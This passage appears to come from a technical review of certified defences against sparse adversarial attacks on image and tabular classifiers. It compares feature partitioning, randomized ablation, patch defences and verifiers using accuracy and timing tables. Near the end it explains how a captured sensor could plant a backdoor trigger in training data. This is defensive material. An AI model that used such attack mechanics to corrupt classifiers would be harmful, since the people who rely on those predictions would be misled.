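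On the image datasets, too, the best number of submodels, T, rises with the number of changed pixels. Among the ensemble sizes that Hammoudeh and Lowd compared on MNIST, 25 submodels do best against 8 changed pixels, 60 against 12 or 16, 130 against 24, and 240 against 32. On CIFAR-10, the best T is 115 for 13 pixels, 250 for 26 and 500 for 52. Across all four datasets, the best T is between about three and ten times the budget, except at radii so large that the ensemble hardly beats a constant answer, so a designer can start by searching that range. It is worth trying several values close together, because some strides work poorly on images. On CIFAR-10, 35 submodels have a clean accuracy of 69.9%, while 40 reach 75.0%.

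One trained ensemble is enough to compute certified accuracy at every radius, but each new number of submodels, T, requires training another. The designer should compare these ensembles on validation data and keep the test set for the final accuracy measurement. Hammoudeh and Lowd plot the best certified accuracy at each radius across all their ensemble sizes. No single ensemble achieves that whole curve, because different parts of it come from different values of T.

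The ensemble with the highest certified accuracy is not always the one to use. For a budget of four columns on Weather, T = 21 certifies 1.9 points more than T = 15 but gives up 5 points of clean accuracy. Suppose an attacker falsifies up to four columns in a share α of the rows, picked without regard to how easy they are. Average accuracy is then at least

(1 − α) × clean accuracy + α × certified accuracy at r = 4.

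By this measure, a single model does best if the attacker reaches fewer than about 19% of the rows, even assuming that every attack on it succeeds. Between about 19% and 72%, T = 15 is the best of these ensembles. T = 21 beats T = 15 only if the attacker reaches more than 72% of the rows.

The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, but someone who falsifies a sensor probably picks the rows where a wrong answer does the most damage. A water company might accept many more false alarms to get a guarantee on the one pump that supplies a hospital.

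On a small test set, several values of T may have certified accuracies too close to tell apart. On Ames, the certified accuracies at r = 4 for T = 21, 25, 31, 35 and 41 all lie between 41.0% and 43.7%, a difference of eight houses out of 293. Clean accuracy falls from 65.5% to 52.9% as T rises from 21 to 41, so the smallest of these ensembles is the sensible choice.

### Comparing with a constant answer

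A program that gives the same answer to every input is unaffected by any number of changed features, so its accuracy is the minimum that a certified defence has to beat. On Ames, always predicting the median price of the training houses is correct to within 15% for 92 of the 293 test houses, or 31.4%. The table compares this with the best ensemble at each radius.

| Radius r | Best T | Certified accuracy (%) | Houses certified | Houses more than the constant answer |
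|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 72.0 | 211 | 119 |
| 3 | 21 | 50.2 | 147 | 55 |
| 5 | 35 | 38.2 | 112 | 20 |
| 6 | 41 | 34.5 | 101 | 9 |
| 7 | 65 | 32.4 | 95 | 3 |
| 8 | 101 | 31.7 | 93 | 1 |
| 10 | 101 | 31.4 | 92 | 0 |

From about r = 8, the defence adds nothing on this dataset. The ensemble of 101 submodels shows why. Each submodel gets only three or four columns, many of them probably only weakly related to price, so it does best by predicting something near the middle of the market. The ensemble is right for 98 houses without an attack and for 92 after ten changes. Certified accuracy that hardly falls as r grows can therefore look like robustness when the model makes little use of most of its input.

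The other datasets reach this point later. On Weather, the best ensemble certifies 22.9% against ten changed columns, while always predicting the median training temperature scores 21.9%. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding figures for 130 changed pixels are 12.6% and 10%.

The comparison matters most when one label is much more common than the others. If 98% of the rows in the pump table are "sound", always answering "sound" gives 98% certified accuracy at every radius. The company should therefore calculate certified accuracy separately for the rows that came before a failure, where always answering "sound" scores zero.

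### How much of the cost comes from the data

Part of the loss of accuracy is unavoidable. If two inputs have different labels and differ in at most 2r features, no classifier can label both correctly and keep both predictions the same when any r features change. Changing half of the differing features in one input produces a third input within r changes of each, and the classifier cannot give it both labels. Robustness against r changes therefore requires redundancy, meaning that enough features must indicate the label for it to remain identifiable after any r of them are changed.

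Voting over disjoint groups requires more than that, because enough of the groups must each contain enough information on their own. An artificial example shows how large the difference can be. Error-correcting codes, which are used to recover damaged data, can spread a label over five columns so that any three determine it and any two reveal nothing about it. A decoder can find and correct any one false column, so it is always right and always has r = 1.

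With five columns, however, only one group can contain three. The other submodels can do no better than guessing, and no division into disjoint groups can certify a larger share of rows against one change than a constant answer would. The data allow a guarantee with no loss of accuracy, so the whole loss comes from the method. Real tables and photographs may contain some redundancy of this kind, though they are not codes. It would be spread over many features and undetectable in any small group.

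Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024), in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, looked for conditions on the data that apply to every classifier. They scale each of the n pixel values to lie between 0 and 1, so that all possible images form a cube with a volume of 1. Suppose a classifier errs on at most a share δ of inputs even when an attacker changes up to ε pixels. Their theorem states that, for at least one class, there is a set S of images such that

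- an image of that class lies in S with a probability of at least 1 − δ;
- the volume of S is at most C·exp(−ε²/n).

Here C = 1/(1 − v), where v is the share of the cube that the classifier assigns to that class. Pal and colleagues call such a class localized because nearly all its images lie in a small part of the cube.

The proof depends on a property of high-dimensional cubes. For any region that is not tiny, almost every point of the cube can be moved into the region by changing relatively few coordinates. If the region is the set of points where the classifier gives some other label, then most of the cube is within ε changes of a wrong answer, and only a small volume is safe. For the classifier to be robust, nearly all images of the class must lie in that safe volume.

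However, the theorem requires very little at the radii that feature partitioning can certify. For 12 changed pixels on MNIST, exp(−144/784) is about 0.83. If the class takes up a tenth of the cube, C is 1.11, and its images only need to fit into 92% of all possible images, which any real class does easily. The exponential factor does not fall to 1% until about 60 changed pixels. The theorem therefore cannot explain why certifying robustness to 12 changed pixels lowers accuracy by 12 points.

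Localization alone is also not enough, because the sets for different classes may overlap. Pal and colleagues prove a converse that also requires separation. If each class has all but a share δ of its images in its own set, and at most a share γ of its images lie within 2ε changes of another class's set, then some classifier has an error of at most δ + γ under attack. The argument about pairs of inputs uses the same distance of 2ε.

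They turned this idea into a classifier called Box-NN, which learns a collection of labelled boxes. Each box gives a permitted range for every pixel. The distance from an image to a box is the number of pixels outside their ranges, and the image gets the label of the nearest box. Changing one pixel alters each distance by at most one, so it narrows the gap between two distances by at most two. If the nearest box is 20 pixels away and the nearest box with another label is 47 away, closing the gap of 27 takes at least 14 changes, so r = 13.

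Box-NN reached a median radius of 13 on MNIST, one more than the best run-off ensemble, without dividing the features. But it still trades accuracy for robustness, as it is less accurate than the smaller ensembles when the attacker changes few pixels or none. Pal and colleagues found its boxes hard to train on more complicated images and report results only for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images.

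### An analogy from poisoned training data

A conjecture about training data suggests that division and voting may be close to the best possible defence. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, consider an attacker who inserts and removes training examples. They conjecture that if even the most efficient learning method needs n clean examples to classify a given input reliably, no defence with N training examples can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. Their reasoning is that if one example in n is poisoned, any sample large enough to learn from will probably contain a poisoned one.

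Dividing the N examples into parts of size n gives T = N/n submodels. Putting this into the earlier formula gives

r ≈ (p − q)/2 × N/n.

This matches the conjectured limit up to a constant factor, as long as p − q does not become tiny. Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for three simplified tasks, including one that is pure memorisation and one in which each class forms a round cloud of points.

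The argument about training examples may not carry over to features. Training examples are independent draws from the same source, so any n of them are about as good as any other n, whereas features differ from one another and can depend on one another in structured ways. If the argument did carry over, and an accurate prediction needed m of the d features, a defence could survive at most about d/m changed features, and the accuracy that feature partitioning loses would be close to the minimum.

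The codes from the earlier example are a counterexample to the analogy. A code can spread a label over 1,000 columns so that determining the label takes 500 of them, and a decoder can still correct 250 false columns, whereas the analogy would put the limit at around two. Such a limit could hold for features only under further assumptions about the data, and whether photographs or sensor tables meet them is an open question.

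The practical side of the conjecture carries over better. If submodels can learn as much from less, the designer can use more of them without losing accuracy. Wang and colleagues tested this with more varied data augmentation. On CIFAR-10, the new submodels matched the old ones with half the data, which allowed twice as many submodels. The ensemble then tolerated roughly twice as many poisoned examples at similar certified accuracy. On a set of traffic signs, the number of poisoned examples tolerated more than tripled. The new submodels also trained for three to five times as many passes through their data, with smaller batches, so augmentation may not explain all of the improvement.

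For features, the equivalent would be a submodel that recognises a photograph from 20 pixels as well as today's submodels do from 41. Hammoudeh and Lowd trained small networks from scratch, so there may well be room for improvement, but no training method can recover information that 20 pixels do not contain.

### Certificates that use the inside of the submodels

Everything so far assumes that one change is enough to control a whole submodel. Dropping that assumption could alter the best T. Suppose it takes at least k changes to turn any one submodel's vote. The approximate radius then becomes

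r ≈ kT(p − q)/2.

The ordinary certificate sets k = 1, so only adding submodels can raise the ceiling. But larger groups may be harder to overturn. If k grows in proportion to group size, which is proportional to 1/T, then kT stays constant, and adding submodels narrows the lead without raising the ceiling.

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) presents evidence that this can happen when the attacker flips training labels. For each submodel, its method, EnsembleCert, calculates how many labels in that submodel's part of the data the attacker must flip to make it output each possible label. It then finds the smallest combination of flips that changes the winning label.

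Suppose five submodels vote 4–1 between two labels. The ordinary certificate guarantees that the result survives one flip. If overturning the four winning votes takes 6, 9, 10 and 12 flips respectively, the attacker must overturn two of them, which takes at least 15 flips. The prediction therefore survives 14 flips. With many labels and submodels, finding the combination that takes the fewest flips becomes a version of the knapsack problem that a computer can solve quickly.

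On CIFAR-10, EnsembleCert certified robustness to a median of 219 flipped labels with 10 submodels and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, the median was 356 with 12 submodels and 82 with 1,200. These medians cover only correctly classified images, so they cannot be compared with the medians for feature partitioning, and they do not reflect differences in accuracy.

The advantage of few submodels also depends on how they are trained. The results come from strongly regularised models, in which a penalty limits the influence of any single example. Under weak regularisation, a few flips can overturn even a submodel with a large part of the data, and the median on CIFAR-10 rose almost in proportion to the number of submodels. This trend reversed at a moderate penalty. For another type of submodel, the median on CIFAR-10 hardly depended on the number of parts until the parts became small, as expected from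 the formula when kT is constant.

In some tests, not dividing the data worked best. In telling the digits 1 and 7 apart, a single model still had a certified accuracy of close to 80% at the number of flips where its best ensemble had fallen to zero. However, these models are unusual because they are the mathematical limit of neural networks with infinitely wide layers, which makes an exact count of the flips possible. For ordinary networks, the same calculation has to rely on looser bounds.

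A similar result for features would be valuable because small ensembles keep most of their clean accuracy. With five submodels on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy is 91.8%, and the median radius of 2 means all five agree on at least half of the test images. If someone could prove that changing any one submodel's vote requires changing at least four pixels, an attacker would need at least 12 pixel changes to change three votes, and the median radius would be at least 11. Reaching 11 today takes 55 submodels and lowers clean accuracy to 70.3%.

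The method of combining how many features must change to alter each submodel's vote would work unchanged for disjoint groups, since each changed feature still affects only one submodel. But the proof for the individual submodel is missing. It would have to guarantee, for a given input and each wrong label, a minimum number of features in the submodel's group that must change before it outputs that label. That minimum must be above one in enough submodels to make a difference.

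This may be harder for features than for labels. Regularisation can limit the influence of one flipped label among thousands of examples, but a submodel receives only 205 pixels, and the attacker can give the changed one any value. The one-pixel attack of Su and colleagues caused misclassifications even in networks that received the whole image. Their search failed on most images, which is encouraging, but other attacks might succeed on those images.

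Such a proof would also have to cover falsified training data, as the ordinary certificate already does. A minimum calculated for a trained submodel covers only changes to the input, so the extra radius would hold only against evasion attacks unless someone also bounds the effect of a falsified training column.

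## Choosing between feature partitioning and other certified defences

Feature partitioning loses accuracy, and whether that loss is reasonable depends on how much other methods lose for the same guarantee. The closest alternative is randomized ablation, which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2019. It trains one model instead of many and takes a vote over that model's predictions on thousands of copies of the input, each showing a different random set of features.

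### How randomized ablation works

Let d be the number of features and e the number left visible in each copy. To classify an input, the method

1. picks e features at random and masks the rest;
2. runs the model on this copy and records the label;
3. repeats both steps many times with new random picks;
4. predicts the most common label.

The model trains on inputs masked in the same way. Because the mask changes with every copy, the input must distinguish masked pixels from black ones. (An FPA submodel doesn't need this, since the same pixels are always blank.) Levine and Feizi therefore encode each brightness s as the pair (s, 1 − s) and each masked pixel as (0, 0). Filling masked pixels with the average grey worked almost as well. A rival method from the same year filled them with random values, so the input didn't show which pixels were genuine, and its median radius on MNIST was 4 pixels,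 compared with 8 for Levine and Feizi's method.

The certificate rests on counting the copies that an attacker can reach. If none of the visible features in a copy has changed, the copy is the same as before the attack, and so is its label. The share of possible copies that show at least one of r changed features is

Δ = 1 − C(d − r, e) / C(d, e),

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n. The attack can raise or lower any label's share of the vote by at most Δ. If the leading label has a share p₁ and its strongest rival p₂, the prediction is safe as long as p₁ − Δ > p₂ + Δ, or p₁ − p₂ > 2Δ.

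With e = 2, the five columns of the pump table form ten possible pairs. Four of them include vibration, so falsifying that column gives Δ = 40%. If all ten pairs vote "sound", at least six still do after the attack, and the prediction does not change. If only nine do, the attacker may force a 5–5 tie. With two false columns, seven of the ten pairs include at least one of them, so even a unanimous vote does not guarantee the prediction.

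The company could run all ten pairs and get an exact answer, but on CIFAR-10 there are nearly 10⁵⁰ ways to choose 25 of the 1,024 pixels, so the method must estimate the shares from a sample. Levine and Feizi used 1,000 copies to find the leading label and another 10,000 to estimate its share, while later work used up to 100,000. If no label clearly leads in the sample, the classifier abstains.

Randomized ablation relies on sampling, so its guarantee is probabilistic. The user picks a failure rate α, and each certificate holds with probability at least 1 − α. Levine and Feizi used α = 5%. Hammoudeh and Lowd used 0.01% when they compared ablation with FPA. At that rate, a company that certifies 10,000 rows a day should expect at most one false certificate daily. FPA's certificates are deterministic, and they also cover changes to training features, which ablation's certificates do not.

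### A tighter count for the same vote

The ablation figures in older papers are often too low for a fair comparison. Levine and Feizi originally estimated only the leading label's share and assumed that all the other votes went to a single rival. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020) estimated the shares of all the labels together in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*.

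Suppose the leading label gets 60% of the vote on a CIFAR-10 image, its strongest rival gets 20%, and e = 25. Ignoring sampling error, the original calculation gives the rival the remaining 40%, so Δ must stay below 10%, which allows four changed pixels. Using the rival's actual 20% raises the limit on Δ to 20%, which allows eight.

The improvement is largest when e is small and the vote is scattered. When Hammoudeh and Lowd ran both versions on CIFAR-10 with e = 10, the median radius rose from 0 to 10. With each version at its best setting, the median radius rose from 7 to 10 on CIFAR-10 and from 8 to 10 on MNIST.

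Jia and colleagues also refined the radius formula using the fact that every true share is a whole number of copies divided by C(d, e), but this made a negligible difference in practice. More usefully, they proved that no method can certify a larger radius for the top label without assumptions about the underlying model. Improving ablation's certificates therefore requires better models or using information about their internals.

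Their analysis also covers top-k predictions, for which the certified radius is within one feature of the best possible. On ImageNet, when an attacker can change five pixels, the true label provably stays first for 60.8% of images and in the top three for 69.2%.

From here on, "ablation" means the improved version.

### Accuracy and radius on images

In Hammoudeh and Lowd's AAAI 2024 comparison, FPA had the larger median radius on all four datasets when each method used its best setting.

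| Dataset | FPA, median radius | FPA, clean accuracy (%) | Ablation, median radius | Ablation, clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | 62.4 | 10 | 64.7 |
| MNIST | 12 | 87.2 | 10 | 93.1 |
| Weather | 4 | 76.1 | 1 | 75.2 |
| Ames | 3 | 65.5 | 1 | 67.2 |

The two defences' best settings can differ greatly in how many features each vote is based on. Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest comparing settings where T is about d/e, so that a submodel's input and a masked copy contain roughly the same number of features. Their detailed results, which use run-off voting for FPA, include several such pairs.

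| Dataset | T | e | FPA, clean accuracy (%) | Ablation, clean accuracy (%) | FPA, median radius | Ablation, median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 100 | 86.2 | 80.1 | 4 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 50 | 81.4 | 72.8 | 7 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 40 | 25 | 75.0 | 68.1 | 10 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 105 | 10 | 63.6 | 61.7 | 12 | 10 |
| MNIST | 10 | 80 | 98.7 | 98.4 | 4 | 6 |
| MNIST | 20 | 40 | 96.5 | 96.1 | 8 | 9 |
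| MNIST | 40 | 20 | 91.3 | 90.1 | 11 | 9 |

FPA is more accurate in every pair, but ablation has the larger radius when each vote draws on many pixels. With 20 disjoint groups, ten changed pixels can affect ten submodels, half of the vote, so the radius cannot exceed 10. In ablation with e = 50, some masked copies show two or more of the changed pixels, and the attacker gains nothing from the extra ones. Ten changed pixels therefore affect only about 40% of the copies, and the largest possible radius is 13. In general, the largest possible radius is about 0.69d/e for ablation and 0.5d/e for disjoint groups.

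Comparing the methods' clean accuracy at the same guarantee is more useful for choosing a defence. The next table gives each method's highest clean accuracy among the settings Hammoudeh and Lowd list with a median radius of at least the stated number of pixels.

| Median radius at least | CIFAR-10, FPA (%) | CIFAR-10, ablation (%) | MNIST, FPA (%) | MNIST, ablation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 86.2 | 84.1 | 98.7 | 98.8 |
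| 6 | 81.4 | 80.1 | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| 8 | 78.6 | 72.8 | 96.5 | 97.4 |
| 10 | 75.0 | 64.7 | 96.1 | 93.1 |
| 12 | 66.6 | not reached | 87.2 | not reached |

On CIFAR-10, FPA loses less accuracy than ablation at every level of robustness, and its lead reaches ten points at a median radius of 10. On MNIST, ablation is slightly more accurate up to a radius of 8. At a radius of 6, ablation makes little more than half as many mistakes as FPA, but the FPA results listed jump from 10 submodels to 15, and a number in between might narrow the difference.

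FPA's advantage on CIFAR-10 depends heavily on the strided division. With 25 submodels, random division and a plurality vote, FPA certified 42.5% of the images against eight changed pixels. Ablation certified at least half of them against nine, with only 35 visible pixels per copy compared with 41 per FPA submodel. Even the largest gain from run-off voting on CIFAR-10, 3.8 points, would not have made up the difference. FPA may therefore not beat ablation on images if the designer cannot find a good division.

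Ablation cannot benefit from striding in the same way, because its certificate assumes that every set of e pixels is equally likely. Its single network must also handle any pattern of visible pixels, while each FPA submodel handles only one.

The networks also differed, since ablation ran on Levine and Feizi's published code and FPA used a small network chosen for quick training. This is unlikely to explain a ten-point gap, because when Levine and Feizi tried a larger network on CIFAR-10, accuracy on single masked copies rose by at most 1.7 points.

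Unlike FPA, ablation has results on full-size photographs. On 400 ImageNet test images, with 1,000 of the 50,176 pixels visible in each copy, Levine and Feizi's original version had a clean accuracy of 61.0% and a median radius of 16 pixels. The same type of network without the defence scored about 76%.

### Tables, and the effect of the model type

The comparison on Weather and Ames confounds the choice of defence with the choice of model. FPA used boosted trees, while ablation used linear models because its training on random masks does not work with ordinary tree methods. Hammoudeh and Lowd's results for FPA with linear submodels make it possible to separate the two effects.

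| Dataset | Method | Setting | Clean accuracy (%) | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | FPA, trees | T = 5 | 85.3 | 2 |
| Weather | FPA, linear | T = 5 | 83.3 | 2 |
| Weather | FPA, linear | T = 15 | 76.2 | 3 |
| Weather | Ablation, linear | e = 45 | 75.2 | 1 |
| Ames | FPA, trees | T = 5 | 84.6 | 1 |
| Ames | FPA, linear | T = 5 | 82.1 | 1 |
| Ames | FPA, linear | T = 15 | 66.6 | 2 |
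| Ames | Ablation, linear | e = 60 | 67.2 | 1 |

On Ames, at a median radius of one column, FPA with linear models is 15 points more accurate than ablation, and using trees instead adds less than three points. So the type of model accounts for only a small part of FPA's lead.

Ablation's lower accuracy probably comes mostly from using one set of weights for every mask. Suppose two columns are copies of each other. A linear model should give each column half the weight when both are visible, but the full weight to one when the other is hidden. Ablation's weights have to be a compromise between these cases, while each FPA submodel always gets the same columns and can fit its weights to them. On Weather, ablation scored 78.6% with 65 of the 128 columns visible, while linear FPA scored 83.3% with about 26 columns per submodel.

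A neural network could learn to adjust its weights to the mask. Ablation might therefore do better on tabular data than these figures indicate, but Hammoudeh and Lowd did not test this.

### Running time

FPA certifies a prediction much faster than ablation because it runs only T submodels, while ablation runs its model up to 100,000 times. Hammoudeh and Lowd measured both times on one desktop computer, using the settings with the best median radius.

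| Dataset | Ablation, seconds per prediction | FPA, seconds per prediction | FPA is faster by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.4 | 0.0073 | 743 |
| MNIST | 0.68 | 0.0029 | 235 |
| Weather | 0.31 | 0.0001 | 3,134 |
| Ames | 0.38 | 0.00035 | 1,082 |

A pump controller that needs an answer every second could not use ablation on CIFAR-sized images with these settings. But Levine and Feizi found the same median radii on MNIST and ImageNet with 10,000 copies and α = 5% as with 100,000 copies and α = 0.1%, so a user who accepts a higher failure rate can use fewer copies and cut most of the computation time.

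Ablation trains faster than FPA on images. One ablation network for CIFAR-10 took about 1.7 hours to train, compared with 3.8 hours for 25 FPA submodels and 17.4 hours for 115. Across both image datasets, FPA took 2 to 11 times as long as ablation. The FPA submodels are independent, so they can train at the same time on separate machines.

On a single machine, FPA's faster predictions make up for the extra time spent training 115 submodels after about 10,500 certified predictions, roughly the size of the CIFAR-10 test set. On tabular data, FPA is faster at certified prediction and also at training, because boosted trees train quickly. Training eleven submodels for the Weather dataset took 141 seconds, while training one ablation model took almost an hour and a half.

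### When the changed pixels lie together

Some attackers can only cover one spot, for example with a sticker on a road sign. A certificate for any r pixels also covers a patch of r pixels, but a defence designed for a single patch can certify more because the attack is more restricted.

Derandomized smoothing (Levine and Feizi, 2020) adapts ablation by replacing the random sets with a short fixed list, such as all vertical bands of a given width. It runs every one, so the guarantee no longer involves chance. For example, if an image has 32 columns and each copy shows a band four columns wide, with bands at the edge wrapping around, a five-by-five patch touches 8 of the 32 bands and leaves 24 safe votes. A patch one pixel high and 24 wide changes one pixel fewer but touches 27 bands, which is too many for any prediction to be certified. The guarantee therefore depends on the shape of the patch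 as well as the number of pixels it changes.

Hammoudeh and Lowd compared the methods on CIFAR-10 using eight rectangular 24-pixel patches, from 1 × 24 to 24 × 1, and a 5 × 5 square. They also included the patch defences BagCert (2021), which is less sensitive to shape, and patch IBP (2020), which tracks the range of values a patch could produce inside the network. BagCert's authors supplied its figures privately because its code is not public.

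| Method | 24 pixels, worst shape (%) | 24 pixels, best shape (%) | 5 × 5 square (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPA, run-off | 41.6 | 41.6 | 41.0 |
| Ablation | 37.3 | 37.3 | 36.4 |
| Derandomized smoothing | 0.0 | 72.7 | 57.7 |
| BagCert | 43.1 | 60.2 | 60.0 |
| Patch IBP | not tested | not tested | 30.3 |

For a single square patch, BagCert certifies 19 points more than FPA, but its lead falls to 1.5 points for single rows and columns, its worst shapes. FPA's 41.6% also covers attacks on 24 pixels scattered across the image or split among several patches, which the patch defences' certificates do not cover. However, the FPA ensemble here has 180 submodels, and ensembles of about that size classify only 56% to 58% of unattacked images correctly, a large drawback for a user who only needs protection against a single patch.

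The patch defences in this table date from 2020 and 2021. The comparison leaves out later ones, such as the vision-transformer defence that Salman and colleagues published in 2022, so specialised defences may now have a larger advantage.

In 2022, Levine and Feizi applied the idea of a fixed list of masks to sparse attacks of any shape. Their certificate is deterministic, like FPA's. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, it still covers only changes to the input and generally needs a model trained on masked data, so ablation's difficulty with trees remains. Hammoudeh and Lowd did not include the method in their measurements.

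### Nearest boxes instead of votes

Box-NN, the nearest-box classifier from 2024, has a median radius of 13 pixels on MNIST, one more than FPA and three more than ablation. On Fashion-MNIST, its median radius is 22 pixels, against 16 for Levine and Feizi's original ablation. Pal and colleagues did not compare it with FPA or the improved ablation on Fashion-MNIST, so its lead over the best of these defences may be smaller than six pixels.

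Box-NN's one-pixel lead over FPA on MNIST is also uncertain. The theorem behind Box-NN guarantees a label when the number of changed pixels is less than half the gap between the two nearest distances, but the formula for certified accuracy also counts images where the number is exactly half the gap. For a gap of 26, the theorem certifies 12 pixels and the formula gives 13. If the median image has a gap of exactly 26, Box-NN and FPA tie under the theorem.

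The boxes are hard to train because the distance to a box is the number of pixels outside their permitted ranges. Small adjustments to the box usually leave that number unchanged, so the training procedure gets no indication of which way to change the box. Pal and colleagues start with narrow boxes around randomly chosen training images and replace the count with a measure of how far the pixels fall outside their ranges. This works on images of digits and small pictures of clothing.

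### Checking an ordinary network

All these defences replace the original classifier with one that is easier to certify. A verifier leaves the network as it is and tries to prove, for one input, that no change of up to r pixels alters the label. This doesn't reduce clean accuracy, but it doesn't make the network more robust either. If changing one pixel can fool the network on some image, the verifier can only confirm the weakness, not fix it.

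Verification is difficult because an attacker can choose four of MNIST's 784 pixels in about 15.6 billion ways and then give them any values. Most verifiers avoid listing cases by calculating the lowest and highest value that each neuron could take. The usual techniques assume that the set of possible inputs is convex, meaning that every point on a straight line between two possible inputs is also possible. Sparse changes violate this assumption. If an attacker can alter only one pixel, the midpoint between two images with different altered pixels is not a possible input, because it has two altered pixels.

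*Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) describes the smallest convex set that contains all the sparse changes, and gives a way to calculate exact bounds over it for any weighted sum of the pixels. Suppose changes to three pixels could raise such a sum by at most 5, 3 and 1, and the attacker may change two. The true maximum is the sum of the two largest effects, 5 + 3 = 8. Letting all three pixels vary gives 9, and the overestimate becomes much larger with 784 pixels. Another simple convex set allows twice the largest effect, or 10.

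Building the calculation into CoVerD, a 2024 verifier that gives exact answers for sparse attacks, made it between 1.24 and 7.07 times as fast on its hardest benchmarks, with a geometric mean of 3.16. The tests used ordinary networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Verification might also prove that an attacker must change several pixels to overturn one submodel's vote, a proof that small FPA ensembles lack. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's method can limit the attacker to a chosen subset of pixels, which fits a submodel that sees only its own group. Their experiments cover single networks, so we don't yet know whether a verifier can prove enough about FPA's submodels in a reasonable time.

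### Matching the method to the need

| Need | Method to try first | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| A table whose columns come from different sources | FPA with boosted trees | Losses grow quickly beyond a few columns |
| Small photographs, scattered changes | FPA with strided groups and a run-off | Slow to train with many submodels |
| Simple images, median radius up to about 8 pixels | Ablation | Slow predictions and a small chance of a false certificate |
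| Full-size photographs, scattered changes | Ablation | About 15 points of clean accuracy lost on ImageNet |
| One patch of known, favourable shape | Derandomized smoothing | No guarantee at all for some other shapes |
| One patch of unknown shape | BagCert | No public code |
| Simple images, largest possible median radius | Box-NN | Less accurate when few or no pixels change |
| An existing network that must stay unchanged | An ℓ0 verifier such as CoVerD | Proves only the robustness the network already has |

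## Checking that the guarantee holds in use

Every certificate for a partitioned ensemble depends on the property that changing a feature changes the input of only one submodel. Software can break this property without an error message or a drop in accuracy, and it will then report certified radii that are too large.

### How one feature can reach several votes

Normalisation can easily cause a leak between groups. Suppose the water company's software divides each row by its largest value before passing the columns to the submodels. A row with a temperature of 60, a pressure of 4, a vibration of 2, a flow of 120 and 800 hours since the last service becomes 0.075, 0.005, 0.0025, 0.15 and 1. If an attacker sets the vibration to 80,000, the temperature submodel receives 0.00075 instead of 0.075, and the other submodels' inputs change too, so one false column can affect all five votes. Subtracting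 each image's average brightness causes a similar leak. Scaling every column by its own constants, fixed at training time, is safe.

Missing values cause a less visible leak. If the software estimates a missing pressure from the vibration and the flow, the pressure submodel depends on the vibration sensor, but only in rows where the pressure is missing. Using the median of past pressures instead avoids this.

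If a shared encoder network turns the whole input into a list of numbers and the designer divides those numbers among the submodels, the guarantee does not cover the original features, because each number can depend on every feature. Running the encoder separately on each group of features preserves the guarantee against evasion. But if the encoder was trained on all the columns, a falsified training column can influence every submodel.

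Some designers replace the vote with a learned combiner, a model that sets each submodel's weight. If the combiner uses the full input, one feature can change the result without changing any vote. If it uses only the votes, the usual formula is still wrong when the weights are unequal. With weights of 5, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the first submodel alone determines every result, so a unanimous vote has a radius of 0 instead of 2.

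### A test for leaks

The following test finds all four faults:

1. Run the same row twice and check that every submodel gives identical scores.
2. Change one raw feature, before any preprocessing, to its lowest and highest normal values, to an absurdly large value, and to "missing".
3. Count the submodels whose scores change. With disjoint groups, only the submodel that owns the feature may change. With overlapping groups, only the φ submodels that share it may.
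4. Recompute the winner from the votes and compare it with the system's output.
5. Repeat this for every feature on a sample of rows, including rows with missing values.

The test compares scores because a leak may shift a submodel's scores without changing its label on the rows tested. It uses extreme values because smaller changes may not reveal a leak. In the normalisation example, a false vibration of 700 would not affect the other submodels, because 800 would still be the largest value in the row.

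| Fault | What the test shows |
|---|---|
| Dividing by the row's largest value | All submodels change, but only at very large values |
| Filling gaps from other columns | More than one submodel changes, but only in rows with gaps |
| Shared encoder | Most submodels change, whichever feature is altered |
| Combiner that uses the full input | At most one submodel changes, but the output can disagree with the vote |

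Testing each of CIFAR-10's 1,024 pixels on 115 submodels takes 117,760 submodel runs per image for each test value. A quicker test changes all the features outside a submodel's group at once and checks that the submodel's scores stay the same. This takes only 115 runs and detects a leak, but it doesn't identify which feature caused it.

Neither version can try every value, so passing the test is not a proof. A stronger safeguard is to give each submodel its own preprocessing program that receives only the raw columns in its group. Other columns then cannot reach that submodel at prediction time.

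### When the attacker also controls the training data

An attacker who takes control of the vibration sensor early can corrupt its column in every training row as well as in today's. For example, the sensor could report exactly 7.77 whenever the pump is sound. A single model trained on all the columns may learn to predict "sound" from 7.77 and ignore the other columns. The attacker then completes this backdoor attack by reporting the trigger, 7.77, just before a failure.

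With disjoint groups, only the vibration submodel can learn the false rule, and the other four votes stay the same. Hammoudeh and Lowd define their guarantee to include this case. Let X be the training table and x the input, and let X′ and x′ be the versions after the attack. If D(X, X′) is the set of columns that differ in at least one training row, and D(x, x′) is the set of features that differ in the input, the prediction is safe whenever

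|D(X, X′) ∪ D(x, x′)| ≤ r.

An attacker who alters columns 1 and 2 in the training data and columns 2 and 3 in the input has altered three features, because column 2 counts only once.

The company has only the data it received, which an attacker may already have changed. It can still compute r from the votes on that data. If the attacker changed at most r columns, the genuine data are within r columns of the received data, so an ensemble trained on the genuine data would make the same prediction. In that case the attack did not change the prediction, though the prediction may still be wrong.

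Other defences do not protect against a captured sensor. Randomized ablation protects only against altered inputs. Deep partition aggregation and its relatives typically tolerate corruption of less than 1% of the training rows, but a captured sensor corrupts every row.

The danger is greatest with vertically partitioned data, in which different parties supply different columns for the same rows, as when a bank, a shop and an insurer each hold some of the facts about the same customers. If each party's columns form one group, the party can train its own submodel and send only its votes. The certificate also covers a party that lies about its vote, because the proof already allows for an attacker who chooses the output of any submodel they reach.

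### The claim of 1.25 million altered pixels

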